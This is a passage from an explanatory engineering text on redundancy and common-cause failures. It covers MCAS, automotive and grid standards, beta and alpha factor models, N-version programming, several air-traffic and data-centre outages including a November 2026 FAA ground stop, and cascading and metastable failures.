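The plane had a new flight control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing first planned MCAS for high speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it could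 move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, so the assessment did not require a second sensor. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, Boeing based that rating on the assumption that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds, first by pulling back on the control column and then by trimming the stabiliser back.

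Boeing had checked this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that these tests did not simulate a fault that could trigger MCAS, such as a false reading from the sensor. On the accident flights, the false reading also caused conflicting instrument readings and several warnings, including a stall warning that shakes the control column. The pilots had to make sense of all this while the nose was dropping.

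On the Indonesian plane, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Each time the captain trimmed the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not trim enough to keep the plane level. The evening before, a different crew had flown the same plane with the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Recovery was possible, but the assessment had treated it as certain. Boeing had some evidence to the contrary. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that one of the company's own test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

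The KNKT concluded that the single-sensor design had met the certification requirements, and that the assumptions about pilots were wrong even though they followed industry guidelines. Those assumptions affected the failure's severity rating, which determines whether a single sensor is acceptable. The same rules would have prohibited the design if the failure had been rated catastrophic.

The FAA let the plane return to service in November 2020 with new software that compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS switches off. MCAS can activate only once for each high-angle event, and it cannot move the stabiliser beyond the point where the pilots can control the plane with the column alone. Neither sensor can now trigger MCAS by itself. The loss of either one disables it, which is acceptable because the plane can fly safely without MCAS.

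Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on how manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times, and the FAA revised its 2024 guidance accordingly. Manufacturers should now consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and should not use pilots as a substitute for sound design. But the FAA still does not think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of crew error. An analyst may assume that pilots will respond correctly if the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive. A manufacturer can therefore still use that assumption to obtain a lower severity rating, although it needs better evidence.

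### Cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, allows some single points of failure but limits their share of all faults. The standard assigns each hazard a level from A to D according to how serious the hazard is, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could control it. The last factor relies on an assumption about drivers, which could be wrong in the same way as Boeing's assumption about pilots.

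The standard calls a fault single-point if it leads directly to the hazard and the part has no safety mechanism, such as a monitor. A residual fault is one that slips past an existing mechanism. The single-point fault metric is:

1 − (rate of single-point faults + rate of residual faults) / total fault rate

The total covers random hardware faults in the safety-related parts. The target is at least 90% at level B, 97% at level C and 99% at level D. For example, an electronic brake controller might have these fault rates:

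| Part | Faults per billion hours | Dangerous unless caught | Share caught | Dangerous and not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 600 | 600 | 99% | 6 |
| Pedal sensor | 300 | 300 | 99% | 3 |
| Output driver | 100 | 20 | None | 20 |

The metric is 1 − 29/1,000, or 97.1%, which is enough for level C but not level D. The output driver accounts for 20 of the 29, even though it has the fewest faults overall. If engineers add a monitor that catches 95% of the driver's dangerous faults, only 1 of the 20 goes undetected and the metric rises to 99%.

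The ratio can improve without making the car any safer. Suppose the engineers replace the processor with one that fails twice as often, and improve its monitor so that it catches 99.5% of the faults. Six dangerous processor faults still get through, but the controller's total has risen to 1,600 faults, so the metric improves to 99.4%. The standard therefore also sets an absolute target, which at level D is fewer than 10 dangerous failures per billion hours. Both versions of the controller have exactly 10, so they just miss it.

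### The power grid

When a transmission line short-circuits, relays detect the fault and circuit breakers disconnect the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. But if a single battery powers all of a substation's relays and breakers, and that battery has failed, none of them can act. Equipment at neighbouring substations must then isolate the fault, which takes longer and disconnects healthy lines too.

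In 2011, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) raised concerns in Order 754 about how grid planners studied single points of failure. The planning standard came to require a study of relays with no backup. Its current version, TPL-001-5.1, took effect in 2023 and also covers communication links, battery supplies and the control circuits that trip the breakers. Planners simulate a fault on the grid together with the failure of one of these components. They may leave out a single battery if a control centre monitors it for low voltage and a broken circuit, so prompt detection can take the place of a second battery.

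The standard does not prohibit single points of failure. If the grid performs unacceptably after a fault between one conductor and the ground, planners must prepare a corrective plan. For a fault on all three phases, which is rarer but more severe, they only have to evaluate possible remedies, even if the simulation shows cascading outages. FERC proposed requiring corrective plans for those cases too, but dropped the proposal in 2020. The weaker requirement for the most damaging cases makes sense only if they really are rare.

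### Counting failures or estimating probabilities

Engineers have long disagreed about whether safety rules should be deterministic or probabilistic. Deterministic rules require that no single failure can cause harm, however unlikely that failure is, while probabilistic rules limit the chance of harm from all causes combined.

The best argument for probabilistic rules is that counting failures can favour the more dangerous design. A safety function that depends on one component with a 1-in-a-million chance of failing when needed breaks the single-failure rule. The function would pass if it needed only one of two independent components to work, each with a 1-in-100 chance of failing, even though it would then be 100 times more likely to fail. A strict rule can also make operators spend money on a second copy of a part that rarely fails, when the greater danger is a combination of three ordinary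 failures.

This argument has had some influence on nuclear regulation. In 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff set out alternatives to the single-failure criterion, one of which would have replaced it with reliability guidelines. The existing criteria already take probability into account, since designers need not design for the whipping and flying debris from a burst pipe if they show that a rupture is extremely unlikely. Newer rules, in eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, start with safety criteria for the whole plant and require design features, human actions and operating programmes to meet them together.

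The best argument for deterministic rules is that nobody can check the probabilities that matter most. A fleet of 1,000 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion flight hours, so the design would be obsolete long before anyone could confirm a failure rate of 1 in a billion per flight hour. A calculated figure that low usually comes from multiplying larger probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. An inspector can check whether a plane has a second sensor much more easily than whether its failure rate is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷.

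The FAA traces the target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour to rough estimates by British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They then assumed that a plane had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided by 100 to get a target for each. The FAA says the figure is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. It also accepts a calculated result up to three times the target, because calculations of such low probabilities are so uncertain.

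Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow a plane on the ground. The old American rule required manufacturers to assume that a reverser would deploy in flight and show that the plane remained controllable. Under the 2024 revision, they can alternatively show that in-flight deployment is extremely improbable and cannot result from a single failure, an approach the FAA had already accepted for many designs. Air Tech Consulting objected, citing three recent incidents. The FAA replied that these were false indications or failures of a primary lock, and that no reverser had deployed.

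In June 2023, after the comment period closed, a thrust reverser on a FedEx MD-11 deployed in flight. The FAA noted that the MD-11's reversers had not been certified under the reliability approach, but the manufacturer had relied on reliability analysis for part of the flight envelope and on controllability for the rest. One event cannot settle whether the calculated probability was wrong, but it shows the value of designing a plane to survive even a failure calculated to be very unlikely.

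For catastrophic failures, the FAA's combination of a ban on single failures and a probability limit seems the better choice. The ban reduces the harm from a bad probability estimate, and the probability limit rules out designs whose two backups are both unreliable. For less severe failures, duplicating everything would add cost and maintenance, so a probability limit alone is easier to defend, provided the severity rating is right.

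## Why redundant components fail together

Redundant components usually have the same design, and often the same installer, maintenance schedule and surroundings. One cause can therefore disable them all, as when the wrong oil disabled both boiler pumps. Analysts cannot foresee every such cause, but they can estimate how often redundant components fail together and include that rate in their calculations.

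### The beta-factor model

The simplest model of how redundant components fail together dates from 1975. It divides a component's failures into independent ones, which affect only that component, and shared ones, which disable every component in the redundant group at once. The fraction of failures that are shared is called β (beta).

Suppose two identical trains each have an unavailability of Q. The shared part of Q is βQ, and the independent part is (1 − β)Q. Both trains are down if a shared cause has disabled them, or if each has failed independently:

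P(both fail) ≈ (1 − β)²Q² + βQ

If Q is 0.001 and β is 0.05, the first term is 0.0000009 and the second is 0.00005. The total is about 0.000051, roughly fifty times the 0.000001 that the analyst would get by assuming independence. Shared failures account for 98% of that total, even though only one failure in twenty is shared.

A third identical train barely helps. It reduces the independent term almost to zero, but βQ stays the same, so the total falls only from 0.000051 to 0.000050. If the trains were independent, the third would have made the system 1,000 times safer. Halving β helps far more, cutting the total to 0.000026. A third train of a different design, with no causes in common with the other two, would be better still. Even if its unavailability were 0.01, ten times theirs, it would make the system about 100 times safer.

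Shared failures also change the results for the cooling system with two pumps, a controller and a power bus. The pumps' unavailability was 0.01 each, and the chance of losing cooling came to 0.00025. If β is 0.05, the pumps' contribution rises from 0.0001 to 0.00059 and the total to 0.00074. In the fault tree, the analyst adds an event K that disables both pumps:

Top = C + P + K + AB

K alone is enough to lose cooling, as is the valve the analysts left out, but K does not correspond to any single part on the drawing.

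### Estimating β

Suppose the operators of many two-train systems have recorded 190 failures of one train alone and 5 events in which both trains failed from the same cause. Those 5 events account for 10 train failures, so β is 10/200, or 0.05. One more double failure would raise it to 0.059. With so few events, one investigator's opinion about whether two failures had the same cause can change the estimate by a fifth.

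A single plant rarely has enough double failures to count, so analysts combine data from many plants. Idaho National Laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* provides starting estimates for American plants, which analysts can adjust with data on a particular type of component. Analysts of Britain's gas-cooled reactors normally set β with the Unified Partial Method, according to Rowlands and El-Shanawany's *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*. They score a system's defences, such as physical separation, and add up the scores. Unlike an industry average, this method gives credit for good design, but the scores depend on judgement.

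### The alpha-factor model

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause disables every component in the group. That is always true of a pair, but in a group of three a shared cause may disable only two. The alpha-factor model has a separate parameter for each number of components disabled: α₁ is the fraction of failure events that disable one component, α₂ the fraction that disable two, and so on.

Suppose each of three trains has an unavailability of 0.001. Of any one train's failures, 95% affect it alone, 3% also disable one of the other two, and 2% disable all three. The shared fraction is 5%, so β is again 0.05, but the two models give different results:

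| Outcome | Beta-factor model | Alpha-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| All three trains fail | 0.000050 | 0.000020 |
| At least two trains fail | 0.000053 | 0.000068 |

The beta-factor model is too pessimistic if one working train is enough, and too optimistic if the system needs two.

The calculation also depends on how operators test the trains, as Degonish (2026) points out in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*. In the record of 190 single and 5 double failures, α₂ is 5/195, or 2.6%. If operators test both trains on the same day, the chance that a shared cause has disabled both is 0.05Q. If they test the trains on alternate dates, a shared failure has twice as many chances to be found, and the estimate from the same record is only about 0.026Q.

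Neither model, in its basic form, considers why a component failed. This matters when an engineer finds one pump broken and needs to know whether the other would start. The other pump is probably fine if the first failed because of a worn bearing, but not if it failed because it had the wrong oil. Idaho National Laboratory has therefore also developed "causal" alpha factors, which depend on the cause of the failure.

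### Two-out-of-three voting

A protection channel can fail by missing a real emergency or by signalling a false one. Adding a second channel helps with only one of these problems. If either channel can shut the plant down, there are twice as many sources of false shutdowns, but if both must agree, one dead channel is enough to prevent a necessary shutdown.

With three channels and a rule that any two can order a shutdown, the system tolerates one wrong channel of either kind. If each channel has a 0.01 chance of each kind of failure, and all failures are independent, the results are:

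| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Both of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Voting does not protect against failures that share a cause. Suppose a boiler has three water-level sensors, and sludge makes two of them stick at the same normal reading. When the water runs low, the voter accepts the two wrong readings and rejects the correct one. If 5% of failures have a shared cause (β = 0.05), the chance that two-out-of-three voting misses an emergency rises from 0.0003 to 0.0008.

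The voter can also become a single point of failure, because it is in series with all three channels. A shared power supply can be one for the same reason. If the voter has a 0.001 chance of failing to pass on a shutdown order, it is a bigger risk than the three channels together. Some systems also use a common clock so that the voter compares readings taken at the same moment. If the clock stops, every channel may stop too.

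Engineers can give each channel its own power supply and use three voters instead of one. They can also wire the contacts in the shutdown circuit so that any two channels can break it, which removes the need for a separate voter. But all three channels may still depend on one final device, such as a fuel valve, in which case that device needs a backup too.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Two identical pumps may wear out at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, tries to avoid this problem by having separate teams write programs from one specification. A voter then compares the programs' outputs. The hope is that the teams will make different mistakes, so that two correct programs can outvote a faulty one (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026).

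If two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, they will both fail on only 1 input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem, each deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

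Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level for the particular problem they studied.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined why separately written programs failed together. Programmers who had never spoken to each other often had trouble with the same parts of the problem, such as awkward geometrical cases. The researchers doubted that minor changes, such as using different programming languages, would have made much difference.

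Supporters of N-version programming, including Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent it, objected that the experiment used students as programmers, that its acceptance tests were too easy, and that it lacked the strict development rules the method calls for. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed the work, and that the experiment had tested only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

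The criticisms are a good reason not to apply the factor of ten to other projects. Professionals working under stricter rules would probably make fewer mistakes. But the experiment gives no reason to think their remaining mistakes would be independent, since a difficult input is likely to be difficult for everyone.

Diverse programs can still be more reliable together than alone, even when some of their failures coincide. In the experiment, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Similarly, if two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and 5% of each program's failures coincide with the other's, both fail on 1 input in 20,000. That is fifty times the rate independence would predict, but still only a twentieth of the rate for one program alone. A second program may not be worth its cost, however, because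 the same money could pay for more testing of the first.

Safety engineers often have to show failure rates of around one in a billion, which a million tests cannot confirm. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that neither experiments nor other arguments are enough to justify assuming that redundant programs fail independently at such low rates. An engineer who wants to claim that a second program lowers the failure rate therefore has to test the pair for about as long as a single program with the same target.

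Cost used to limit N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap, although different AI models can also make the same mistakes.

### The 2023 UK air traffic failure

On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control received a plan containing two different waypoints with the same name, both outside UK airspace. According to NATS, which runs the service, the system could not safely reject the plan and went into a fail-safe mode. Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process* notes that the backup was supposed to take over seamlessly. It took over, but it ran the same software and received the same plan, so it stopped as well.

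Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, which was much slower, so controllers limited the number of flights. Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* estimates that 700,000 passengers were affected, 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled. NATS said safety was maintained throughout.

The backup would have helped if a disk had failed in the primary system. It was useless against this flight plan because β is 1 for a software fault that the same input triggers in every copy, so ten more copies would also have stopped. A backup with different software might have survived, but it would have been cheaper to have the system set aside the one plan it could not process, alert a person, and carry on with the rest.

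NATS has changed the system so that the same problem cannot recur. The change does not protect it from other unexpected inputs. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* makes 34 recommendations, many of them about responding faster to the next failure.

### The 2025 Dallas outage

On 19 September 2025, flights at Dallas's two main airports stopped for about five hours after the centre that handles their approaching and departing planes lost data services, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. American Airlines said that two fibre-optic cables had been cut by accident, which affected both the primary and secondary data paths, Government Technology reported. The telephone company Frontier blamed a third-party contractor in Argyle, Texas, according to ARY News' *Dallas airports return to normal after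 over 2,000 flights disruption*.

The FAA said its contractor, L3Harris, had "failed to ensure that redundancies in the system functioned properly", according to Aviation Week's *Cut Cables Trigger Dallas Flight Disruptions*. L3Harris says on its web page *FTI network managed services* that its network for the FAA uses several local carriers to ensure redundancy. But using several carriers across a national network does not guarantee that the two lines into a building are separate. They may still share a trench, or one carrier may rent capacity on another's cable. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the two Dallas paths shared a route or the backup failed for another reason.

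The FAA also blamed outdated infrastructure, which is a less convincing explanation because new cables along the same route would have been just as easy to cut.

A backup can also fail without any shared cause. On 28 April 2025, controllers guiding planes into Newark lost radar and radio for 90 seconds. The primary data line had failed, and Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025) quotes an FAA official telling senators that the second line "did not kick in like it was designed to do". If the second line was already faulty, this was a latent failure, which regular switchover tests might have caught. Such tests would not reveal that two cables share a trench, so engineers also have to check where the cables run.

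### Digital controls in American nuclear plants

A reactor with four identical digital protection channels can satisfy the single-failure criterion and still lose all four to one software defect. American regulators have worried about such shared failures since 1969, and in 1993 they adopted a policy for digital systems. The policy required that if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the plant have a diverse means of performing either that function or a different function that would serve the same purpose.

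In 2022 the NRC's staff asked for more flexibility, and the commissioners approved a revised policy in May 2023. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* has four points:

1. The applicant must assess the whole plant's defence in depth (its successive layers of protection) and its diversity. Systems that matter more to risk need a more thorough assessment.
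2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common-cause failure, using realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach that includes probabilities, or both.
3. The applicant must show that each failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it does not contribute significantly to risk. If the failure is significant and no other measure is adequate, the plant must have a diverse means of coping with it.
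4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions that are unlikely to fail along with the digital system. An applicant may propose another approach that is equally safe.

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) sets out which defences reviewers can accept. One is diversity within the digital system, where different parts can each perform the safety function alone. These parts must not share a power supply, memory, data bus or communications module whose failure could defeat the function. They also must not share engineering or maintenance tools that could affect all of them, because a fault in one tool could put the same error into two otherwise different programs.

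Testing can also be enough, but only for very simple devices, because the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. A device with 64 on/off inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations. At a million tests a second, testing each combination once would take more than 500,000 years, not counting sequences.

Applicants may propose other measures, such as the NRC's example of a watchdog timer that works independently of the system's software and puts the actuators in a safe state. The timer can catch a program that freezes, but not necessarily one that keeps running and gives wrong answers. For less important systems, reviewers can accept a qualitative argument that failure is unlikely, based on the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience.

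If the applicant cannot rule out a common-cause failure, the plant can cope with it by other means, such as an existing backup shutdown system, a new diverse system, or operators who have enough time to act by hand. The equipment does not have to be safety-grade, but it must be good enough for the job and unlikely to fail from the same cause. The applicant may also show that the consequences would be acceptable without any further action.

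The assessment must cover unwanted actions as well as missing ones. For example, a defect might start only part of the emergency cooling system while the displays show that all of it has started. Operators could take longer to recognise and correct this than they would a complete failure to start.

The revised policy does not make every plant add a second system, with its own maintenance and false alarms, to guard against a failure that might do little harm. Its weakness is that someone may have to estimate how likely a shared software defect is, and the NRC itself says that traditional design analysis cannot predict the likelihood of these failures. An applicant can avoid making that estimate by assuming that the defect exists and showing that the plant would survive it. A claim that the failure is too unlikely to matter deserves much more suspicion. Diversity is also hard to measure. The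 NRC has a method for scoring it but warns reviewers not to rely on the score alone, because nobody has benchmarked the method.

The policy and the guidance for reviewers are not regulations. In December 2025 the commission proposed adopting the 2018 version of IEEE standard 603, which would add a binding requirement for designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The 1991 version in the existing rules has no such clause. The NRC's proposal, *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), would treat the standard's list of ways to meet the requirement as guidance only.

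Operating experience gives only a rough idea of how common these failures are. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, describes an earlier Brookhaven National Laboratory study of reports from American plants between 2005 and 2016. The laboratory found 97 events involving digital systems, 18 of them potential or confirmed common-cause failures. The resulting 19% is not a sound estimate of β, because some of the 18 were only potential common-cause failures, and because plants have to report serious events, including some shared failures, but not every broken component.

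A separate industry database covers more routine failures, but its entries often lack the information needed to estimate β. The 2026 analysis found 636 potential digital failures in it. The cause was unknown for 88.5% of the hardware failures and 61.2% of the software failures, so analysts often cannot tell whether two failures shared a cause.

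## How one failure spreads through a system

Redundant parts can also fail one after another without sharing any flaw. In a cascade, one part's failure leads to others, for example by cutting off something the remaining parts need, leaving them with more work or flooding them with messages. To show that a system can survive a failure, engineers therefore need to know how each part's failure can affect the others, as well as how many spares there are.

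### Loss of a shared service

A failure spreads most simply through a shared service, as when the boiler's main breaker opened and cut power to the standby pump. It can also spread through a shared building. Skores (2025) reports in *The FAA has had equipment issues for decades, causing real-world problems* that a contract employee set fire to the FAA's regional control centre near Chicago in 2014, and that for more than two weeks afterwards the centre could not control traffic.

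Some services fail slowly enough for people to step in. Servers keep running for a while after their cooling stops, so staff may have time to restart it before the room gets too hot. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* describes a failure in August 2023 in which staff ran out of time. Two data halls had seven chillers between them, five running and two on standby. A voltage dip stopped the five, and only one of the standbys worked. The three people on the night shift could not restart the others before the cooling water became too warm for them to restart at all.

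The staff then shut down the servers. With less heat to remove, the water cooled and the chillers could start again. But the heat had damaged some storage hardware, and with so many storage machines off, some customers lost access to every copy of their data. The copies protected against a broken disk, but they all depended on the same cooling.

### Work that moves to the survivors

A backup usually takes over the work of whatever has failed. If it has too little capacity for the extra work, it fails too.

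Suppose N equal units share the work, and each has a utilisation of u, the fraction of its capacity in use. If one unit fails and the others divide its work equally, each survivor carries:

Nu / (N − 1)

The survivors can cope only if this is no more than 1, so before the failure each unit must satisfy:

u ≤ (N − 1) / N

If three servers each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other two must each carry 3 × 70% / 2, or 105%. When one of those fails, the last server must carry 210%. If the three had been running at 60%, the other two would have carried 90% each after the first failure, and the service would have continued.

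To survive k losses, the units must stay at or below (N − k)/N:

| Number of units | Highest utilisation that allows for one loss | Highest utilisation that allows for two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Not possible |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Each of the three servers becomes a single point of failure when their load rises from 60% to 70%. The wiring diagram stays the same, so an engineer who checks only the diagram will miss the change. The load can rise gradually as the number of customers grows, or suddenly if a manager decides that servers running at 60% are a waste of money.

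The formula also overstates the safe load, because queues build up well before a server is full. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random, the average response time is the processing time divided by 1 minus the server's utilisation. A request that needs 10 milliseconds of processing takes an average of 25 milliseconds at 60% utilisation, 100 milliseconds at 90%, and one second at 99%. Engineers who want each surviving server to stay below 80% have to multiply the limits in the table by 0.8, which lowers the limit for three servers to 53%.

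When a component fails, the remaining components do not always share its load equally. When a power line fails, the electricity it carried shifts to the remaining lines according to their physical properties, so a neighbouring line can overload while others have spare capacity.

### Retries and metastable failure

Failing components can also create extra work. A program that gets no answer often sends its request again, in case the first one was lost. This helps when a message is occasionally lost, but it adds to the load when the server is already overloaded. Retries multiply across layers of software. If three layers each make up to three attempts, one click by a user can lead to 27 requests to the database.

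*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its original cause has gone. A trigger, such as a brief fault or a surge in traffic, starts the overload, and a feedback loop sustains it.

Suppose a database can handle 1,000 requests a second and users send it 700. If a request gets no answer within a second, the user's program sends it once more. The network then fails for ten seconds. When it recovers, the waiting requests arrive together and the database falls behind. Its answers now take longer than a second, so the programs send every request twice, which makes 1,400 a second. The database works at full speed, but most of its answers arrive after the programs have stopped waiting for them. The outage can continue for hours after the network recovers.

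Operators can end this outage by switching off the retries or blocking some users. While each request arrives twice, the database can catch up only if users send fewer than 500 requests a second. If they had been sending 400, the system would have recovered by itself, because the doubled load would have been only 800. Between 500 and 1,000 requests a second, the database works normally but is vulnerable. Bronson and colleagues point out that many operators run their systems in this vulnerable range all the time because it is more efficient.

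*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) identifies 22 such failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports. It attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to this mechanism. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so these figures do not measure how common metastable failures are overall, but they show that the problem is not limited to one company's software.

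Huang and colleagues also distinguished loops that add work from loops that reduce capacity. The Australian chiller failure resembled the second kind. The voltage dip was over, but the water was too hot for the chillers to restart, and without the chillers it stayed hot. The staff broke the loop by removing load.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The FAA's telecommunications network carries radar data and radio calls between control centres and remote sites. L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, has been replacing copper lines with fibre, using routers made by Juniper, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The Juniper routers connect the modern parts of the network to the older ones, which use Cisco routers.

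On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried to install one of the Juniper routers at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, but could not get it to work and suspended the job. He tried again on 13 November. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the explanation given by the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford. The technician did not know that a fault in the primary fibre line was preventing the router from configuring itself properly. He eventually forced the installation through, and the resulting configuration sent a flood of signals over a backup copper line and into the wider network.

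Older equipment began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The work in El Dorado also appeared to set off problems at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional (en route) centres and at several facilities that guide planes near airports.

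The network never failed completely, so controllers could still land the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air. Life-saving, police and military flights continued. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called intermittent contact with aircraft "a risk that we're unwilling to tolerate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *What caused the national ground stop?* (2026). Halting departures kept more aircraft from entering airspace where controllers could not rely on their equipment.

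L3Harris blocked the El Dorado and Amarillo sites to stabilise the network. The FAA disabled the broadcasting function on the routers where the flood began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. The network recovered after technicians cut off the two sites, which suggests that the flood needed its source to keep going and so was not a metastable failure.

Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although the FAA says the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Cancellations passed 18,000 over three days, and the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

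All the published explanations are preliminary. Most come from organisations that could share the blame:

| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Bryan Bedford, FAA | A bad installation and improper configuration, complicated by the fault on the fibre line, exposed a weakness in the network's design. |
| Sean Duffy, Transportation Department | L3Harris configured and placed a sound router wrongly, so messages circulated in a loop. Its monitoring was also inadequate. |
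| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made the problem worse. |
| Cisco | L3Harris put routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, when they belonged at its centre, and was slow to detect the instability. |
| HPE | The Juniper router worked as the installer had configured it. |

Cisco's explanation comes from a report seen by The Wall Street Journal. The explanations conflict less than they seem to, because two routers can work together in one configuration and fail in another. Duffy and Cisco both say the two types of router are compatible if properly integrated. L3Harris says it has asked a router manufacturer to change its software, while HPE says it has received no such request. The Wall Street Journal's sources say the request went to Cisco, which would make both statements true.

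Officials said in the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* that the same Juniper device had been installed in the network at least 68 times before without trouble. This makes a general defect in the router less likely and suggests a problem with the El Dorado installation, such as the fibre fault or the configuration. But one badly configured router at a remote site should not be able to disrupt 17 control centres, so the network's design is partly to blame even if the technician made a mistake.

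The department had not seen El Dorado as a single point of failure. Asked why the work took place on a busy Friday afternoon, Duffy told senators that officials had expected the site to have little or no effect on national airspace, KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reported. Losing the site would probably have had only a local effect, but officials had not allowed for what could happen if it sent too much traffic.

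On 2 December Duffy asked the department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's own oversight. He also accused the company of withholding its network logs. MeriTalk reported L3Harris's reply that FAA officials had begun reviewing them at its headquarters on 14 November. The logs should help investigators determine whether the fibre fault, the configuration or the older routers contributed most to the failure.

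### Alarms that fail silently

A cascade does more damage if operators find out about it late. According to The Wall Street Journal, it took hours to trace the November flood to El Dorado, with help from an FAA employee. Cisco's report says L3Harris prolonged the flood by detecting the instability late. L3Harris says its operations centre is fully staffed around the clock. A similar problem occurred in November 2009, when a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic across the country. The FAA found that a system meant to warn engineers of overloaded routers had failed.

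The best-known case of alarms failing silently is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the US-Canada task force's 2004 final report, alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled at 2:14 p.m. without any sign that it had stopped, and the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. When the server running the software failed, a backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later.

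Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the region's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. For much of that time the operators did not understand what was happening, even though other utilities were phoning them about it. The collapse became unstoppable shortly after 4:05 p.m. Because the alarm was broken, people lost most of the time they had to intervene, though the alarm fault did not cause the lines to fail.

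An alarm system can send a regular "still working" signal to a separate device, which alerts the operators if the signal stops. The separate device must not depend on anything the alarm system monitors. Microsoft's outage pages had this kind of dependency in September 2020, when customers could not sign in to its services. The pages that reported on the outage also required them to sign in, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*.

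### Recovery actions that prolong the failure

Operators and automatic systems can also make a cascade worse while trying to stop it. For example, a monitoring program may treat any server that responds too slowly as broken and remove it. If the server is only overloaded, removing it shifts its work to the others, which then slow down and look broken too. Some programs therefore stop removing servers once a large share of them seem broken.

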